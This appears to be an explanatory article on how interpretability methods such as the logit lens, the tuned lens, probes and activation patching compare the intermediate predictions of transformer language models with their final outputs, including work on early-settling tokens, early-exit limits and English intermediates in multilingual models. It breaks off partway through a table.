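# Agreement between internal token salience and output predictions in transformer language models

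## How a transformer turns hidden states into words, and what can be compared with the output

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in a text and computes the probability that each word or part of a word in its vocabulary comes next. The computation runs through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and anyone with a copy of the model can inspect the intermediate results. These show which words of the prompt the model gives more weight and which next words it already favours. Interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, has a sizeable literature on whether these priorities agree with the word the model finally outputs. The answer matters to engineers, who could save computing time by stopping a model once its prediction no longer changes, and to safety researchers, who would like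 to learn from a model's internals what its text leaves out.

### From prompt to next token

The model first splits the text into tokens, the units of its fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rarer word several. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for exploring language models, gives the example of "Colosseum", which Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The largest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers, and 48 layers, according to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist.

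Each layer has two parts. The attention module moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention runs in parallel units, the heads. Within a head, the vector at position t yields a query, and the vectors at t and at all earlier positions each yield a key and a value. Later positions are off limits. The head takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension d, and applies softmax, a function that exponentiates each score and divides it by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

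A(t, s) = softmax over s of ( q(t) · k(s) / √d )

These numbers are the attention weights. A(t, s) is the share of attention that position s receives when the head updates position t. The head adds up the values in these proportions and multiplies the sum by one more matrix to produce its output.

Neither the attention module nor the MLP replaces the vector it started from. Each adds its result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all layers communicate. What one layer writes there stays until another layer actively deletes it. If u(ℓ) stands for everything that layer ℓ adds at one position, and h(0) for the token's own starting vector, the hidden state after the last layer L is

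h(L) = h(0) + u(1) + u(2) + … + u(L)

Two steps lead from this vector to words. The model normalises it, which means roughly that it rescales the vector to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of a row with the normalised state is that token's score, its logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

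p = softmax( W · norm(h(L)) )

The software around the model then picks a token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes drawing it at random according to the probabilities, but the software can also take the top-ranked one. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

### An example small enough to work by hand

This example uses an invented model with two-number hidden states, a three-token vocabulary and no normalisation. The prompt is "The capital of France is". Halfway through the layers, the state at the last position is (1, 2). A later layer adds (3, −1), so the final state is (4, 1).

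| Token | Row of W | Logit, middle state | Probability, middle state | Logit, final state | Probability, final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.19 | 4 | 0.79 |
| France | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.04 |
| the | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.31 | 2.5 | 0.18 |

The final state gives Paris the highest probability, about 0.79. Applying the same matrix, W, to the middle state puts France first, at about 0.51, and Paris last. Multiplying only the later layer's addition by W gives the whole change in scores between the two states: Paris rises by 3, "the" rises by 1 and France falls by 1.

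### The logit lens

Reading the middle state with the final matrix, as the table does, is the method that nostalgebraist proposed in *interpreting GPT* under the name logit lens. With the normalisation put back, the readout at layer ℓ is

p(ℓ) = softmax( W · norm(h(ℓ)) )

The lens uses the model's own output formula with h(ℓ) in place of h(L). The two must therefore give the same result at the last layer, which provides a simple check on the code. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model not to use a word can fail, ran this check on every prompt. When its target word took several tokens, the study could track only the first. This limitation applies to the method generally, because the lens ranks single vocabulary tokens and a concept that needs several has no row of its own in W.

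*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the logit lens by writing the final state as h(ℓ) plus the additions of all later layers, then setting those additions to zero. The readout is therefore what the model would output if the remaining layers contributed nothing. Treating it as a fair account of what the state holds also assumes that early and late layers use the same coordinates.

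The blog post explains how this could fail. A model might perform the same computation as GPT-2 except that each layer first rotates the vector. No information would be lost, but multiplying the intermediate vectors by W would give meaningless results. Suppose the toy model stored its middle state rotated 90 degrees clockwise, as (2, −1), and its later layers were built to work in the rotated coordinates. The state would hold the same information as before, but the lens would now give logits of 2, −1 and 0.5. Paris would rank first with probability 0.79, and the probabilities would exactly match the final distribution. A mismatch of coordinates can therefore produce false agreement as easily as false disagreement.

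Nostalgebraist gave two reasons to expect the coordinates to stay roughly fixed. Each layer adds to its input, so it can easily leave that input unchanged, and weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one large one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which adapts the lens to a chess-playing network, adds a condition on the architecture. Most current language models normalise the input to each attention module or MLP and leave the stream itself untouched. If a network instead normalises the stream between layers, as the chess network does, applying only the final normalisation to an early state does not work.

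Hidden states at different layers need not share a coordinate system. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. A direction in the stream therefore has meaning only through the matrices that use it, and the logit lens uses only the last of these. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) describes the problem as reading every state along output directions that intermediate states do not yet use. Belrose and colleagues raise a further problem. The logit lens treats the missing layers as adding zero, which may be a poor approximation because their average addition can be far from zero and the model may have come to depend on it. Two later methods try to improve the readout. The tuned lens trains a correction for each layer, while the Jacobian lens ranks tokens by how much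 a state raises their chance of appearing now or later, averaged over many texts.

### Weight on the prompt and ranking of the next word

Writers use "salience" for two different quantities, which are easy to confuse here because the toy prompt contains the word "France". Suppose a head at the last position gives the prompt token "France" an attention weight of 0.6, and the logit lens ranks "France" first at the middle layer. The attention weight is a form of input salience, which describes how much the model uses a token already in the text. The lens result is an intermediate readout, which describes a candidate for the next token.

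Now the model outputs "Paris". The readout and the output disagree because they are probability distributions over the same vocabulary with different top tokens. The attention weight on "France" doesn't conflict with the output, since a model should draw heavily on "France" to name its capital, and doing so isn't a prediction that the next word is "France". Input salience can't be compared with the output token by token, because it is a set of weights over the positions of the prompt, while the output is a distribution over the vocabulary.

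One can test an attention weight by changing the input. If "France" matters as much as its weight implies, then deleting it or replacing it with "Italy" should change the output substantially, while doing the same to a token with a low weight should change it little. This test is necessary because a token with a large attention weight can have little effect on the output. The head multiplies the weight by a value vector, and a value vector that is short, or that points away from the head's total output, contributes little whatever its weight. The extreme case is an attention sink, which *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines by the mismatch between a token's huge share of attention and its slight contribution to the task. Typical sinks are the first tokens of a text and strong delimiters. *Contribution Weights* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for the length and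 direction of the value vectors. By that measure, the first token adds very little to the output, and in causal tests on several models, the measure identified the critical tokens better than attention-based scores did.

Attribution methods are more closely tied to the output because they start from one chosen candidate word and work backwards. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) divides each attention module's contribution to a candidate's logit among the prompt tokens. The result still shows only which parts of the prompt raised the logit for "Paris", not which other words were strong candidates.

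Copying is the exception because, when the right answer is a token already in the prompt, the prompt token with the most weight can also be the token the model outputs, so comparing the two directly makes sense. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a mechanism for copying called the induction head. This attention head finds the previous occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and copies that token. If a text has mentioned Ada Byron and has just reached "Ada" again, the head attends to "Byron" and makes the model more likely to output it. If the head puts its weight on "Byron" but the model outputs something else, that is a real discrepancy, and researchers can count how often it happens.

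### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure for intermediate readouts is top-1 agreement, the share of positions where the readout's first-ranked token matches the final prediction. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, report the complement, the percentage of a layer's first-ranked tokens that differ from the final prediction, and call it the decision flip rate. The toy model's single position counts as a flip. A looser version compares the first k tokens on both lists, as *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) does in a study that includes models trained on protein sequences.

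These measures use the token that the final layer ranks first as the standard of comparison, which may not be the token that the software prints. If the software samples at random from the toy model's final distribution, it will print "the" almost one time in five, even though another token ranks first. That mismatch comes from the sampling, not from a divergence between the model's internal states and its output distribution. Studies avoid the problem by comparing against the top-ranked token or by having the model always output it.

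Top-1 agreement counts a miss whether the final token ranked second or 30,000th at the middle layer. Recording the final token's rank preserves that difference. In the toy model, Paris ranks third at the middle layer, which is last in a three-word vocabulary but would be high in a vocabulary of 50,257. Gupta and colleagues use ranks to measure depth by recording the earliest layer at which the final token passes a given threshold, such as the top ten.

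The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions. It takes, for every token v, the logarithm of the ratio between its final and its intermediate probability, and averages these logarithms using the final probabilities as weights:

KL( final ‖ ℓ ) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / p(ℓ, v) )

Here p(v) is the final probability of v, and p(ℓ, v) is its probability in the readout at layer ℓ. The result is zero when the distributions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the divergence between the toy model's middle readout and its final distribution is about 0.93 nats. Exchanging the two distributions in the formula changes the result to about 1.20. A reader of *interpreting GPT* raised this point against the post's first plots, which seemed to show the model moving along a path from input to output. KL divergence does not support that picture because it is not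 a distance.

KL divergence and top-1 agreement can give conflicting results. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 at a middle layer and 0.49 and 0.50 at the final layer, with everything else unchanged. The top token flips, yet the divergence is only about 0.0002 nats. A high flip rate is therefore weak evidence of a changed answer unless the candidates' probabilities were some way apart. Conversely, a middle-layer readout may rank the same token first as the final layer does but give it a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.95, and top-1 agreement would still count this as a match.

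The last measure concerns stability. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) defines the settling layer as the earliest layer at which the top-ranked token matches the final one and continues to match it through all later layers. Dividing this layer's index by that of the deepest layer gives a settling depth between 0 and 1, which allows comparison between models of different sizes. If a readout ranks Paris first at layer 10, France first from layers 11 to 19, and Paris first again from layer 20 onwards, Paris first reaches the top at layer 10 but settles at layer 20. The settling layer can be identified only once the final token is known. *Lexical Reference Frames* notes that the final token isn't available in advance to a system that stops early, so the system stops at the first layer where the leading token's probability passes a threshold. In this example,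 it would output France if France were the first token to pass the threshold, at layer 15.

### Decodable is not the same as used

The lenses translate a hidden state into tokens from the model's vocabulary. A probe can test it for anything researchers have labels for, such as whether a statement is true, what part of speech a word is, or how many items a list has. The probe is a small model, often a single linear layer, trained to predict the label from hidden states while the large model stays frozen. High accuracy on new examples shows that the information can be extracted from the hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, gives several reasons this may not show that the model relies on the information. The probe may have learned something merely correlated with the label. A powerful enough probe can also find patterns in noise,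 so careful studies train one on random labels as well and report the difference in accuracy. Finally, the information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer.

The logit lens has the same weakness, as two versions of the toy model's later layer show. The first version adds (3, −1) whatever the middle state is. The second takes the middle state's second coordinate, which makes France score high, and adds 1.5 times its value to the first coordinate and −0.5 times its value to the second. At (1, 2) this also adds (3, −1), so on the unaltered prompt the two versions are indistinguishable at every layer and under every measure. If the second coordinate of the middle state is set to zero, the first version ends at (4, −1) and its probability for Paris rises from 0.79 to 0.92, while the second ends at (1, 0) and its probability for Paris falls to 0.51. France was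 equally decodable from the middle state in both versions, although only the second used it to predict Paris.

Setting the coordinate to zero is a causal intervention: the experimenter changes a hidden state during the run and watches the output. Deleting a component in this way is ablation. Steering adds a chosen direction to the state, and swapping exchanges one concept's component for another's. Activation patching copies a state from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Van Duijn and colleagues give the usual score for a patch, where "clean" is the run that supplies the state and "corrupted" the run that receives it:

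effect = ( P(patched) − P(corrupted) ) / ( P(clean) − P(corrupted) )

P is the probability of the clean run's answer. If Paris has probability 0.80 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.41 after the patch, the effect is 0.5, half the effect of a complete transfer.

Lincroft and colleagues show a patch that mirrors the toy example. One prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the other is about the Colosseum and leads the model to output Rome. At layer 20, the logit lens ranks France first and Paris third for the state at the token "Tower". Copying that state into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer changes the output from Rome to Paris. Someone who had only the readout would have guessed that the state stood for France, but the later layers used it to produce Paris.

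Erasing a piece of information from a model is weaker evidence when the output stays the same than when it changes. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may still have been using the erased information, since a second copy or another pathway can compensate for the loss. Erasure can also remove too little or damage something nearby.

Measurements on real models confirm that a probe can decode much from a hidden state that the model doesn't use to produce its output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It broke the probe's direction into features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few active components out of many. It then ranked these features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them.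 The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that the probe shared with the model flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. Even ablating the shared features left most answers unchanged, which suggests that the probe had found part of what drives the output, along with much that does not.

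The size of the gap varies with the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models encode a concept's parent category, and linear readouts reached accuracies between roughly 0.5 and 0.9. Two Llama models also scored relatively well when the experimenters used the readout directions to control the models' word predictions. For Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, the readouts were often reasonably accurate while the same directions gave little control over predictions.

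Conversely, a state can affect the output even when a probe can decode little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in vision transformers that count the objects in a picture. In the middle layers, the states at the objects' positions influenced the answer, although linear probes could barely decode the count from them. In the last layer, probes decoded the count accurately from the same positions, but changing those states did not affect the answer. Language models have a similar limit by design, because after the last attention module, the states at earlier positions can no longer affect the next-token prediction, however clearly a probe can decode information from them.

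## Ordinary text: when the final word first appears inside the model

On ordinary text, a language model's intermediate readouts differ from its output at most positions until late in the network. In the first layers, even a trained lens ranks the model's final prediction first at only a minority of positions, often a fifth to a third. The share rises with depth, sooner for words such as "the" and "of" than for most nouns and verbs. Both the model and the lens contribute to the early disagreement.

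### What the logit lens showed in GPT-2

The first observations came from a few passages of text. *interpreting GPT* applied the logit lens to the largest GPT-2 as it predicted the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. The earliest layers gave either nonsense or words of roughly the right kind. Later layers gave better candidates, and by the middle layers the model's final prediction was usually near the top of the ranking. After "an aut", an early readout ranked "oreceptor" first, and a later one ranked the correct "oregressive" first. After "model with 175", the top token changed from "million" to a comma, although the text had "billion". The current input token almost never ranked first, even after a single layer. Nostalgebraist inferred that GPT-2 almost immediately converts its input into a rough prediction and then refines it.

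In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but, surprisingly, the copied word ranked first only in the last few layers.

The method worked less well on other models. Nostalgebraist found in 2021 that it recovered little from the open GPT-Neo models, and that keeping the real last layer in the lens helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues had similar trouble with BLOOM and the smallest version of OPT, where the top-ranked token in more than half of the layers was often the input token itself.

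They also measured bias by comparing the average readout over all positions with the average final distribution. Averaging removes the effect of any particular context, so a gap means that the lens favours certain tokens whatever the text. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 2.7 billion parameters (trained values), the gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open research models, differ by 0.0068 bits.

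### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a correction, which Belrose and colleagues call a translator, between the hidden state and the model's own output formula:

p(ℓ) = softmax( W · norm( A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ) ) )

Each layer has its own square matrix A, which can rotate and stretch the state, and its own fixed vector b. Training starts with A as the identity matrix and b as zero, which makes the formula the same as the logit lens. The model stays frozen while training adjusts A and b to minimise the average of KL( final ‖ ℓ ), the divergence between the model's final distribution and the readout. The target is the model's own output rather than the actual next word in the text, so training does not reward the translator for learning more about language than the model has learned.

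In the toy model, the logit lens gave a misleading result when the middle state was stored in rotated form as (2, −1). A correction matrix that rotates the state back recovers (1, 2) and puts France first. But if the later layer adds (3, −1) to every state, training would also set b to (3, −1), which brings the readout to (4, 1). This matches the final output exactly, with Paris at 0.79. The tuned lens therefore estimates where a state is heading and can miss an intermediate step. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) therefore preferred the logit lens in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, since they wanted to know how close each state was to one from which the answer could be decoded directly.

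The tuned lens is clearly the better predictor. Belrose and colleagues compared the two lenses by perplexity, which is lower when a readout gives more probability to the words that actually follow. The tuned lens had lower perplexity throughout the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and much less bias.

They also tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions in the hidden state whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. In a second experiment, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the ten most influential directions with values from another text and compared how the lens's output and the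 model's output shifted. The shifts agreed better in later layers, so the causal evidence that the lens and the model use the same information is weakest in the early layers.

### Common words in the first layers

In a study posted in October 2025 and revised in March 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut passages of English Wikipedia at random points, gave each model the text before the cut, and used the tuned lens to count which tokens ranked first after each layer. They also sorted each model's vocabulary by how often its tokens occur in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text, and those outside the top thousand make up 35 to 40%.

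After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens for more than 75% of the passages. About a third of the final predictions were among those ten. Tokens outside the thousand most common ranked first for about 10% of passages in the early layers and for roughly four times as many at the end.

Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80% of early top-ranked tokens. The decision flip rate was about 80% when the first layer's top token was among the ten most common tokens and nearly 100% when it was outside the top thousand. The fifth that remained on top in Pythia is still more than chance would explain. "The" makes up only 4 to 5% of Wikipedia's tokens, so a readout that always returned "the" would probably match far fewer final predictions.

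Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". In their explanation, the first attention layers have gathered little context and the model's stored facts lie mostly in the MLPs of the middle layers, so word frequency is the best available basis for an early guess.

### Whether the early guesses belong to the model

A translator would produce much the same pattern even if the early state held no information about the next token. It would minimize the KL objective by returning the same distribution for every prompt, the average of all the final ones. Suppose the final layer gives "the" a probability of 1 after three prompts in ten, and gives a different noun a probability of 1 after each of the other seven. The average gives "the" 0.3 and each noun 0.1, so the translator ranks "the" first every time. The final layer's top token differs in seven of the ten cases, although the early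 state contained no prediction for later layers to revise.

Gupta and colleagues considered whether the lens had created their result. They compared each token's average probability in the tuned lens's readouts with its average in the final output, and found a close match. This rules out a lens that inflates common words, but not one that falls back on base rates, because the fixed readout in the example also matches the averages exactly. They also argue that a bias from training would affect every layer, since every translator has the same objective, whereas common words dominate only in early layers. But a translator would fall back on base rates less in later layers, where states hold more information, so this argument doesn't separate the two explanations either.

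Their retraining experiment is stronger evidence. They trained new translators with the weight of "the" in the objective reduced by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a far rarer word. If the translators only reproduced the weighted word frequencies in their training signal, "the" should almost never have ranked first. In Pythia-6.9B, it was still the second most common top-ranked token in early layers. But the test covered only one word, and other common words kept their full weight. If those words' rows in the unembedding matrix are similar to the row for "the", training on them may have raised "the" as well.

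The logit lens does not confirm this, because it mostly ranks rare tokens first in the same early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute that ranking to the lens's failure to decode early states, and note that the rare group contains tens of thousands of tokens.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, give a reason to suspect that the translator itself produces some of the predictions it appears to find. They fitted a linear map to the tokens' starting vectors and compared its predictions with real bigram statistics, which predict the next word from the current word alone. They measured how improbable each made the actual next token, and the two measures correlated at 0.94 for Pythia 1B and 0.92 for a retrained small GPT-2, but only 0.62 for Pythia 160M. Since no layer had run yet, the map itself must have turned the current word into a prediction. Chang and Bergen conclude that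 the logit lens may be too weak to find many intermediate predictions, while the tuned lens may be strong enough to find false ones.

The same study has evidence that the first layer makes its own contribution. In models of up to a billion parameters, Chang and Bergen isolated small sets of parameters that reproduce bigram predictions with correlations above 0.95. Most of these parameters are in the MLPs, with the largest share in the first layer, and removing them badly damages the full model's predictions. The first layer also rotates the states sharply towards the form they have at the output. Chang and Bergen do not claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction in the first layer, but their results would be consistent with this.

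*Darkness Visible* (2026) estimated the first layer's contribution by applying the tuned lens and the logit lens before and after it, in a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens. On the starting vectors, the tuned lens had a top-1 accuracy of 3.5% and the logit lens 0.7%. After one layer, these rose to 9.0% and 3.0%. The tuned lens can therefore get a few percentage points of accuracy from the current word alone, and the first layer adds several more.

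Early states probably carry information about likely next words, much of it tied to the current word. But when the tuned lens ranks "the" first, that may only mean the state doesn't yet favour a more specific word. If so, a flip rate of 80% measures how much information is still missing after the first layer, not how often the model represented one answer internally and output another.

### Which words settle early

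Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer at which the final token first became the top-ranked token, using 100,000 passages for each word class in each model. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, this happened at about layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the" and at about layer 20 for adjectives, verbs and nouns. Prepositions and punctuation also reached the top rank early.

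The frequency result explains part of this gap. If early readouts rank "the" first after most texts, a final "the" will seem to arrive early even where the match is a coincidence. Gupta and colleagues therefore used a stricter measure, the layer at which the token crosses a given rank for the last time. The order of the word classes stayed the same under this measure.

In the master's project *LayerLens*, Rathi (2026) found a similar order with the plain logit lens, which has no translator that could cause it. In the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B, conjunctions settled at layer 21.9 on average, determiners and prepositions at about 25, nouns and verbs at about 27, and proper nouns at 27.9. The comparison is loose because Rathi tracked the word that came next in the text, not the model's own choice. Rathi also counted tokens whose rank never stabilised as settling at the last layer. No layer ranked the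 correct word first for 81% of verbs, compared with 33% of determiners, so content words may settle late partly because the model fails to predict them.

Word class is only a rough guide to how predictable a word is. In *Darkness Visible*, "Lincoln" after "Abraham" was the top token from the first layer, although it is a proper noun. "Moon" overtook "planet" in the eleventh of the twelve layers, and "second", in a sentence about the speed of light, became the top token only in the last layer.

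The same effect appears within answers of several tokens. Gupta and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in" and kept the cases they answered correctly. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer reached the top rank at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. When the model predicts "City", its prompt already contains "New York". One-token answers reached the top rank at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer reached it at about layer 25 in both.

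Gupta and colleagues suggest that a longer answer may be harder to start because the model must anticipate the rest of it. They also used another language model to pick out wrong answers that still stated a fact. In these, later tokens again tended to appear in earlier layers than the first token, but multi-token answers no longer needed more layers than one-token answers, which makes the explanation less certain.

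The position of the evidence can matter too. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, used the logit lens on questions about a set of documents. The gap between the layer where the correct token first ranked top and the layer from which it stayed there was widest when the relevant document was in the middle of the set.

### Answer options before answers

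Gupta and colleagues tested prompts that restrict the possible answers. Each prompt gave the models four worked examples followed by a new question, from tasks that included MMLU (exam questions with options A to D) and SST (film reviews to classify as positive or negative). In the readouts from roughly the first half of the network, the permitted answers rose to the top of the ranking. The later layers then reordered them. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B's leading letter kept switching, with some bias toward A in the middle layers. On SST, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

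To check the phases without a lens, they used activation patching in Pythia-6.9B. They copied the hidden state at the answer position of an SST review into the answer position of an MMLU question at the same layer. If the early layers only gather the options, the model should still be able to gather the MMLU letters after a patch there. A patch made after the options are gathered should carry "positive" and "negative" into the MMLU question.

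As expected, the model still answered with a letter from A to D after early patches, but after late ones it answered an exam question with "positive" or "negative". Gupta and colleagues then used the tuned lens to predict where this change should occur, by finding the first layer at which the permitted answers filled the top ranks. The predictions agreed with the patching results in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B.

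In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the change too late. The readout already had most of the answer options when the change happened, but the criterion required all of them in their exact form. For the reviews, "Neutral" stayed among the top candidates even though it was not a permitted answer, and in MMLU a lower-case letter sometimes replaced a capital.

The patches are good evidence that the set of possible answers is fixed at the answer position before the final layer. They are weaker evidence about the common words on Wikipedia text. An early patch would leave the MMLU answer intact whether or not the first layers had produced any preliminary prediction, because later attention layers can still bring in the question from earlier positions.

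### How late the output settles in newer models

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. With these lenses, the share of positions where the final token ranked first rose from 20% to 35% over roughly the first fifth of the layers, and reached about 56% around four-fifths of the way through. The logit lens found the final token at about 1% of positions in the first stretch and 3 to 10% in the middle, then rose to 30 to 50% in the last fifth. Anyone using only the logit lens would conclude that the final token appears only near the end. In deeper models, most of the extra layers were in the long middle stretch, where the leading candidate gradually separates from the rest.

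Skipping layers gives evidence of late refinement that doesn't depend on a lens. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports this experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on the computation for later tokens, but it affected the token being predicted about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The logit lens predictions began to converge on the model's final distribution at about the same depth. The second half of the network thus seems to work mainly on the next word.

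Convergence doesn't always continue to the last layer. Curth and colleagues asked models to complete short family stories with a word such as "daughter" or "grandson". From about two-thirds of the way through the model, the logit lens gave family words a very high probability. In almost all the models, that probability dipped in the last layers and the distribution spread out again. Curth and colleagues suggest this may make the model's confidence more accurate. Late layers can also overwrite a correct answer, as happens in some counting errors.

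The order of the lower-ranked words can change after the top word has settled. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) extends the idea of a settling layer to lower ranks and gives an example in which "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

Late settling limits how much computing time engineers can save by stopping before the last layer. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, estimated this limit with a rule that stopped at the first layer whose logits were similar enough to the final ones. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while keeping the loss of accuracy within 5%. The table gives the share of layers skipped on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

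| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Apart from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the newer models allowed almost no skipping. These figures are compatible with the 56% that Lombardo and colleagues found. This is because the rule used no translator and required similar logits across the vocabulary, and a state can indicate the right word well before its logits resemble the final ones.

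Training also affects where convergence happens. Wei and colleagues compared versions of Pythia-12B saved at different stages of training and found that its middle layers resembled the final output less as training went on. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, trained further to follow requests, converged at a later layer than the base version. Gupta and colleagues worked with base models, so a chat assistant's readouts may well agree with its output at a later layer than those models' readouts did.

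## English words inside models answering in other languages

When a language model answers in Chinese, the top-ranked word in its middle layers is often the English translation of the Chinese word it goes on to output. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, measured this in Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. Unlike the first layers, these middle layers already contain information about the next word, and their top-ranked word differs from the output in language.

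### The test on Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues needed prompts with one obvious answer that clearly belonged to one language. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, and found 139. A translation prompt might list four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", without one. Repetition prompts had the model repeat a Chinese word, and cloze prompts had it fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. At the last position of each prompt, they used the logit lens to compute the probability of the Chinese answer and of its English equivalent after every layer.

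In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the network. The English word's probability then rose steeply and fell, while the Chinese word's grew slowly, overtook it and rose sharply over the last five layers. After "fleur", the middle layers ranked "flower" first and the final layer ranked 花 ("flower" in Chinese) first. All three model sizes showed this pattern, and in the largest, which has 80 layers, English led from about layer 41 to layer 70. In the repetition task, the Chinese word's probability rose alongside the English word's. The tuned lens would have been a poor choice for this experiment, because training it to match the final Chinese output could have removed the English words from the readout.

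When the output is 花, top-1 agreement counts "flower" as a miss, just as it would count "table". Suppose a middle layer gives "flower" a probability of 0.6 and 花 0.1, and the final layer gives 花 0.9. The top tokens differ, but the two words together have a probability of 0.7 in the middle layer and at least 0.9 in the final layer, so the concept ranks first in both. Top-1 agreement therefore overstates the divergence when two layers favor the same concept in different languages.

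### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the model works in English, translating "fleur" into "flower" and then into Chinese. If so, interventions that use English material should work better than those that use other languages, and errors typical of English text should appear in the middle layers.

Wendler and colleagues prefer a second explanation, that the middle state represents a concept belonging to no particular language, and that English words lie nearer to it in the unembedding matrix because the model saw so much English. They support this by measuring how closely a state lines up with the matrix's rows overall, relative to how closely the rows line up with one another. In the largest model, this measure stayed at about 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese overtook English. So much of the middle state pointed in directions that barely affect the logit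 lens's output. This is consistent with a language-neutral concept, but those directions could hold other information too. The explanation also predicts that an intervention can change the concept and the language separately, and that the leading language depends on the training data.

A third possibility is that English tokens rank highest for reasons unrelated to the concept. At the same angle to the state, a longer row gives a higher logit. The rows of Llama-2's unembedding matrix have a mean length of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23. Lengthening an average row by one standard deviation would raise a logit of 10 to about 11.5, making the token about 4.5 times as probable. These figures cover the whole vocabulary, so they do not show whether English rows are longer than Chinese ones. Frequency could have a similar effect if the model gives English tokens higher logits whenever the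 state does not yet specify a language. Neither length nor frequency explains why the top word is "flower" rather than "the", so the state must still carry the concept. This explanation predicts the same preference for English whatever the prompt is about.

### Models trained on other languages

Two studies applied the logit lens to models with different mixtures of training text. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2 with two models built for Japanese. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used sentences from Wikipedia instead of word puzzles.

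| Model | Training text | Leading language in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | About 90% English | English, for Japanese answers |
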